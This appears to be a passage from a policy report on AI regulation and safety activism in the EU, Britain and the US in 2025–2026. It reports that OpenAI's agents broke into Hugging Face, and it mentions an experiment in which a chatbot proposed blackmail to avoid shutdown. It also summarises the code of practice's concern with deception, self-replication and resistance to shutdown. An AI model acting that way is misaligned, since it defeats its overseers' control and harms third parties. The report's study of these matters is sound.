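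Manufacturers did best on machinery. The wiki attributes the change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is thin evidence for that, though Germany's large machinery industry gives it an obvious interest. AlgorithmWatch objects that machinery law deals with physical injuries, while AI in a factory may also set the pace of work and monitor workers. Parliament had wanted to treat more kinds of product this way, and the April letter had warned particularly about medical AI. The final regulation amends the machinery and aviation laws but not the medical devices law, so the outcome the letter warned of seems to have been avoided.

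The new law puts the present-harms camp in an awkward position by making it easier for companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. AlgorithmWatch opposes the change because it could make such data a normal part of AI development. But comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group, and the *Gender Shades* audit depended on labelling people by sex and skin type. The objection is stronger against letting companies keep such data than against letting an independent auditor use it briefly.

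### What the lobbying figures cover

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared €10 million of this. The two groups also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

These figures come from the EU's transparency register, where organisations estimate their own spending, often in broad bands, and officials check only some entries. They cover all digital policy, not just AI, and again leave out lobbying in Paris and Berlin, where the push for delay grew. Many of the companies that signed the July letter make aircraft, chips or cars, so a count of the digital industry may miss them. The totals show that campaigners were heavily outspent, but a few conversations in Germany probably did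 more to secure the machinery clause than Meta's spending in Brussels.

### A code for the largest models

The Act sets out its duties for general-purpose models briefly and in broad terms. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how a developer can meet them. Independent experts wrote it after consulting nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must prove in another way that it obeys the law.

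The chapter on safety applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists four dangers that their developers must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and says possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals. The chapter describes the extinction-risk camp's central fear more fully than any earlier EU text.

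For loss of control, a developer that follows the code works through these steps:

1. It describes how people might lose control of the model, for example by the model copying itself to an outside server.
2. It tests whether the model has the abilities and tendencies that this would require, normally with help from outside evaluators.
3. It compares the results with limits that it set in advance, and leaves a margin for error.
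4. It releases the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.
5. If the model later copies itself out of the company's systems, the developer reports this within five days.

This is the closest European law comes to the precautionary camp's demand, because the developer has to make a case for safety before release. But the developer also chooses the limits, which Stuart Russell would have governments set.

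The present-harms camp lost ground during the drafting. Early drafts also required developers to examine large-scale discrimination, but a March 2025 draft made this optional. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew that month because it thought the draft did too little to protect reliable information. In the final version, discrimination is not among the four systemic risks developers must always examine, though they must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others.

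According to the news site Arab48, the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, although Mistral had asked a week before publication for a two-year delay on the whole subject. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and so avoided the code's commitments on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went beyond the Act.

### The first inspections

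The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose the fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers took effect shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold a year earlier, so the unit may have about one person for each.

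Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and that the Commission had been very cooperative until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One set covered safety, including protection against "AI-related risks", independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If an answer is insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

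Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for the copyright questions alone is probably the total for both sets. A request does not mean the Commission suspects a company of breaking the law.

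In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen also gave the Commission's main reaction to the summer's incidents. She said competition had become so intense that companies might release products without enough testing, and that some developers had been unable to control their own systems. She predicted that countries now refusing to regulate AI would soon change their minds. Because advanced models are increasingly hard to assess, the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluators should examine them. She then said the most important task was to develop Europe's own models faster, so the Commission still held the ambitions of the Paris summit despite its alarm about safety.

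### The ban on intimate images

The Commission had not proposed a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament adopted in March 2026, two months after the scandal over Grok's pictures. As Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes it, the ban covers three situations:

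- a company sells a system whose purpose is to make such images or child sexual abuse material;
- a company sells a system without reasonable safeguards against making them;
- an organisation uses a system to make them.

The second is the most important for a product like Grok, because its maker can say that it built a general assistant that users misused. Under the ban, the maker should have taken reasonable precautions before putting the system on the market. The Act does not generally cover private, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is a matter for national criminal law.

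The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. On the same day the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply before they knew exactly how officials would interpret "reasonable".

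AlgorithmWatch accepts that the harm is severe but objects that lawmakers added a high-profile ban to a bill that delayed much else. It points out that the Act still permits emotion recognition on migrants. The complaint about procedure is fair, since the Act already had a review process for adding bans, but waiting for that review would have left the newly banned systems legal for longer.

### Britain without an AI bill

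The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create them. The AI Security Institute therefore depends on the goodwill of companies and the US government. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest American models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had resumed examining them by October.

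ControlAI tried to fill the gap by talking to politicians one at a time. Between late 2024 and May 2025, one staff member briefed more than 70 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules. In February 2026 Lord Hunt, one of these supporters, published *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which asked Britain to lead the world towards a pause. He argued that rivals could agree to one because no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems.

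On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence, let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", and commit Britain to seeking a worldwide ban. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is. But a regulator could hardly wait for a system to demonstrate that ability, so the bill's practical effect would depend mostly on what counted as a precursor.

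Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes the UK bill to ban superintelligent AI and a similar one in the US Congress. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down, as several company heads had proposed, would do nothing to remove the danger. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

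Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in the same month called for a comprehensive AI law and an independent regulator. In TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* he says that the law should cover an AI system's whole supply chain and life cycle. These proposals were much closer to what the present-harms camp wanted. Within a few weeks, Sobel had promoted both a ban on future machines and legal protection from existing ones, and neither demand seems to have weakened the other.

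*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still divided over how far new rules should go. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks. This precautionary rule had no legal force. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

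Days later the government proposed such a power in an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish refusal. She fears this would delay British access to new models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI Act, so such a law cannot explain the British figure, and the EU's Act accounts for at most the difference of four percentage points between the EU and Britain.

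Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, says in *Cyber security* that the bill is too weak. He describes a clause that lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says the minister could not immediately give MPs an example. Reporting a near miss would be voluntary. As he describes it, the clause would help officials investigate something like the Hugging Face attack but would not require a developer to prevent it.

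On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised a cabinet committee on AI and an international "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under the compact, people would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check their work. He did not promise a British law to require any of this, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) confirms that the government wants the agreement first.

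### Who had to wait

The EU postponed most of what the present-harms camp had won in the AI Act, including the checks on hiring, credit and policing software. It kept the bans already in force, reduced the registration duty and added a ban on intimate images. The extinction-risk camp kept its main gain, the safety duties for the largest models, which the Commission began to enforce. In Britain, the extinction-risk camp persuaded a prime minister to adopt much of its language but has not won a law.

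The high-risk duties would have fallen on manufacturers, banks, employers and police forces in all 27 member states, who could each complain to their own ministers. The model duties fell on a few dozen companies, most of them foreign, and were already in force when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The delay to the high-risk duties therefore does not mean that European governments came to care more about extinction than about discrimination.

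The precautionary camp got duties that apply before release, in the code and in the ban on intimate images, but no licensing requirement. AlgorithmWatch warns that companies can now use the time before a law takes effect as a second chance to weaken it. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply for another year.

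## The extinction-risk camp divides over the laboratories, 2025–2026

ControlAI, which drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence, belongs to the part of the extinction-risk camp that wants governments to stop the race between AI companies. Others in the camp work for or advise those companies and try to make advanced AI safe while the race goes on. People from both sides signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but they split in October 2025 over a new statement that, unlike the first, made a demand.

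### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

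Stuart Russell, who signed, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well, but the second goes further than the precautionary camp usually does. It could keep a safe system illegal because people did not want it, whereas a regulator can approve a medicine without checking that it is popular.

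The first signatories included Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October. Signatories from the American right included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did evangelical leaders and a former president of Ireland. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000 signatures, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015.

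The institute also published a poll in which 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll did not show that, and the 64% is a better measure of opposition to such a race.

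Tegmark says that he personally invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign, and that none did.

### Two camps or two plans

Within days Tegmark published an essay called "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?" His Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft, which puts Camp B close to the precautionary camp. He regards the statement as a convenient way to tell the two apart. But he reports that someone at a leading company would have signed it but feared for his career, so a missing signature is weak evidence of what a person believes.

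*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls his framing counterproductive. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement and build superintelligence later, if at all. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. The writer, who favours Plan 1, argues that the plans are compatible and fears that asking people to choose a side will push sincere safety researchers towards colleagues who mainly want status.

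The post adds that Plan 2 gets far more money. In an invented example, if donors gave $200 million a year to Plan 2 and $10 million to Plan 1, another $10 million would double Plan 1's budget but add only 5% to Plan 2's. If extra money achieves less as a plan's budget grows, that $10 million might do more good in Plan 1, even if Plan 2 is more likely to succeed.

One commenter objected that the two plans do conflict, because people who aren't trying to stop the race may want their own side to go faster. The objection is fair when the safety work helps a company build a stronger model, but it is weaker against a university researcher who studies how to contain an AI system.

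Another commenter, whose main project is international coordination, listed reasons why honest people might prefer Plan 2. They may think developers can keep AI controllable by stopping short of some level of ability, or that progress will be gradual enough to correct mistakes. They may fear that a long pause would become unstable or create a bureaucracy that stifles useful research. Some expect governments to agree to a pause only after a frightening demonstration, which someone would have to build first.

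Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject most of this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however careful its builder was. They want a treaty that halts the development of more powerful AI, puts large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring, and outlaws research into more efficient methods. They say the treaty's members should be willing to use force to destroy a data centre in a country that defies it.

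The book suggests a limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. At typical efficiency, eight Nvidia H100s running for a year would perform about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The limit is so low because better methods could eventually make it possible to train dangerous models with little computing power. The limit would also apply to many universities and ordinary companies.

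David Krueger, the AI researcher who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, makes a similar demand for a different reason. In Mattila's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he says the underlying danger is probably more social than technical. He argues that companies that let AI make their decisions will outcompete those that keep people in charge, until hardly anyone is in charge, and that a laboratory that solved the technical problem would not prevent this. Krueger spent about six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, but left because he couldn't campaign there and thought its safety tests gave false assurance. He now runs Evitable, an organisation that wants enforceable international limits, and he thinks the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

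Mattila objects that such limits would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business, and argues that anyone who wants to restrict basic freedoms should have to prove the danger. This reverses the precautionary camp's burden of proof. Krueger answers that the details of a catastrophe are hard to predict. That is reasonable as forecasting, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who starts from Mattila's position.

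### Protests, lawmakers and paid videos

The groups that want to stop or restrict the race use very different methods.

| Group | Main demand | Main method | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An international pause on the most powerful models | Legal protests and contact with legislators | Began in the Netherlands; separate branches in the United States and Britain |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Civil disobedience, such as blocking OpenAI's doors | Mainly San Francisco |
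| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Briefing lawmakers and paying for videos | Based in Britain |
| Encode | Safety laws for AI companies | Lobbying by young people | Mainly the United States |
| Future of Life Institute | The two-condition prohibition | Statements, advertising and grants | More than 35 staff in the United States and Europe |

Reliable budget and membership figures for the protest groups are hard to find, but their crowds are small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The protesters demanded, among other things, that company heads promise to pause if everyone else does.

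A few activists went on hunger strike in 2025, in the Bay Area, Britain and India. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that activists have to come every day and be "actually annoying".

Encode works through legislatures and courts, and opposed OpenAI's plan to free itself from its non-profit parent's control. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group, saying it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. Encode denied that he was.

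Paid videos reach far more people than the protests do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship trained about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output in that time to deal with AI's effects on society.

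Video views are a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, who hosts *SciShow*, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it silly to believe that AI would kill us. Seeking an audience also encourages exaggeration. A video by the YouTuber Drew Spartz about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. The video then reached ten million views.

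### The attacks on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years and had written about extinction risk online. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people for shooting at the house. They released both pending investigation and reportedly found no link to the first suspect.

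PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Many social-media users with no connection to the camp celebrated the attack. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

He had some reason to worry about rhetoric. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He later said he regretted the words. In November 2025 OpenAI had locked down its offices over a threat that a senior member of Stop AI allegedly made, and Stop AI had joined PauseAI in condemning violence.

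Transformer argues that a broad movement would make violence less likely because it gives frightened people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, since few climate activists say that everyone may die within years. A larger movement also has less control over its members, and PauseAI's existing ban on illegal activity did not keep the suspect off its server.

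### What the summer of 2026 changed

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the camp's critics could no longer say that loss of control had happened only in stories and staged experiments. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told the police before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They urged the companies to work together to pace development.

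On 28 July many employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

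The open letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an early estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

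Soares thought the wording much too soft. Experts disagree, he wrote, about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have put off too many signatories. Like the one-sentence statement of 2023, the letter gained broad support by leaving the hardest question open.

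Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares in the company would have begun to vest. *Scoop* reported that his post had more than 115 million views.

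Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10% and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger and Coxon both said that current models could not cause extinction. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also supported Coxon, according to *'They're gambling with our lives'* by the British broadcaster LBC.

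Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

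Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) had compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard because of their slowness. The new essay proposed slowing the technology as well. It set out three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

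### Vindication or capture

People who chose to work inside the companies can claim some credit for this. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, and the inside strategy was meant to produce a company full of people who fear extinction. But people who already feared extinction may have chosen Anthropic for its reputation, so the difference does not show that the insiders changed anyone's mind there.

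Opponents use "capture" for two separate complaints. The light-touch side means that companies want rules that suit them. Super PACs backed by Meta and other technology interests accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, which has funded an election group on the other side. thezvi answers that if companies were using extinction as a marketing story, they would not discourage their staff from talking about it, and the most worried would not have to resign to speak. Coxon's lost shares support this answer. The investor Azeem Azhar suggested another test, checking whether Anthropic would list the risk in the documents for its planned public share offering (SiliconANGLE).

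The other complaint, from inside the extinction-risk camp, is that the companies have captured the movement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". thezvi's answer does not rebut this complaint, because a company that had captured its critics would be expected to discourage worried staff from speaking in public.

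The companies' own explanation is that none can slow down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down, and the numbers show how well the first one does:

| First company's choice (numbers invented) | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
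|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. If a government took two points from any company that raced, racing would earn 2 points if the rival slowed down and −1 if the rival raced. Either result is one point less than the company would get by slowing down, so both would slow down.

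A company that sincerely feared the race would support such a penalty, but so would one that cared only about its own score, because the penalty raises that score from 1 to 3. The endorsements of July 2026 therefore cannot show which kind of company Anthropic or OpenAI is. Sacrifices that a company makes on its own are better evidence. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack and, by Altman's account, halted some of its other work. These steps were sacrifices, though the company had an obvious commercial reason to prevent a second attack. The promise of embedded evaluators is voluntary, like the accord that six companies signed at the White House that September.

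The insiders were right that people who run AI companies could come to support slowing down, which many in Tegmark's Camp B doubted, but Camp B was right that this support would stop short of a binding limit. The two sides can still sign the same text. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Elmore of PauseAI US and the head of MIRI alongside Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the camp's largest donor. It also lists the heads of ControlAI, the French group SaferAI and the Dutch group Existential Risk Observatory, which shows how much of the camp works in Europe.

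### Jobs, children and the fear of dilution

The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, found that people rank extinction last among their worries about the technology, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Sherman, who now runs his own campaign group, told Transformer that the movement should therefore take "side roads" and run "full speed ahead" towards people who worry about their children or a nearby data centre. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, similarly argues that the camp needs allies with votes because the industry will always have more money, and that Congress will write its laws for whoever turns up.

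The writer Anton Leicht fears that a movement that campaigns on every AI issue would drop extinction from its demands, because popular measures, such as a halt to new data centres, may do little to prevent it. He also thinks a badly run popular movement could ruin the camp's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) tries to broaden the movement without losing its aim. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed the declaration, which combines protection for children and liability for companies with a ban on systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. It also calls for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control, a stronger version of the precautionary camp's demand than the one in the AI Act.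 In the institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters, 73% wanted protection for children from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm, and 69% supported a conditional ban on superintelligence. The pollsters made people choose between opposing statements that the institute had selected, so the small gap between the three results is weak evidence of which demand voters would fight for.

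Events in the months after the Hugging Face attack gave some support to campaigners who prefer to talk about extinction directly. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, became convinced of the danger by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to thezvi. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but in September about six members of Congress came to his meeting with one of them and asked how much time was left. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, one senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. None of these lawmakers had to be persuaded through worries about jobs. But they were responding to a real attack and a famous resignation, and campaigners cannot count on more such events.

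Potential allies have doubts as well. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money behind the opposing AI camps has polarised the field and weakened policy just when civil rights need more attention. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, notes that climate campaigners could use many tactics because they shared one goal, and wonders whether people worried about AI could ever agree on one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that the two sides cannot even agree on how much water data centres use.

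## State laws, election money and data centres in the United States, 2025–2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety or algorithmic discrimination, so American campaigners have had to pursue laws state by state. Advocates of light regulation responded by asking for federal preemption, which would override state laws. The two sides have since fought over preemption in Congress, in state capitals and in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when dozens of towns also voted on data centres.

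### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. So did child-safety, civil-rights and AI safety groups, and musicians who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against copying their voices. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband money, then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed deleting the moratorium, which the Senate did on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

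That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because even Cruz voted for deletion once the deal had collapsed. But the moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones, so few people outside the industry had a reason to fight for it.

The industry's main argument is about cost. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects if AI is adopted faster, so the figure depends on how much he assumes state laws slow adoption.

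President Trump's order of December 2025 could not repeal the state laws, and his officials have been looking for other ways to override them. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, voted to seek comments on a new policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the statement's claim that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts sometimes find that a federal statute implicitly overrides a state law, but the FTC cannot make that decision for them through a policy statement.

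Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before a court could rule on challenges to it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, which the legislature had already postponed. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it.

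### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the milder successor to SB 1047. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down.

| State measure | Main duties | Camp it mainly serves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The largest developers publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Extinction-risk | In force since January 2026 |
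| New York, RAISE Act | The largest developers publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | Extinction-risk | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the effects and offer an appeal | Present-harms | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | Mainly notices to people affected by automated decisions | Present-harms, in a weaker form | Signed in May 2026 |
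| Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill | AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems | Extinction-risk | Withdrawn in 2026; Fiefia plans to bring it back |

Illinois's SB 315 is the same kind of safety legislation as the Californian and New York laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, so the threat of lawsuits did not deter her.

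The safety laws demand less than the precautionary camp wants. A developer in California writes its own plan, decides what risk is acceptable and needs no permission to release a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with a maximum of at least €15 million for developers of general-purpose models in the EU. The laws are useful mainly because they give officials and the public information and make it illegal for a company to ignore its published promises.

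Present-harms campaigners had less success in Colorado but made progress elsewhere. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in the House. It would impose federal duties on large developers and, in exchange, bar states from adding certain duties of their own for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

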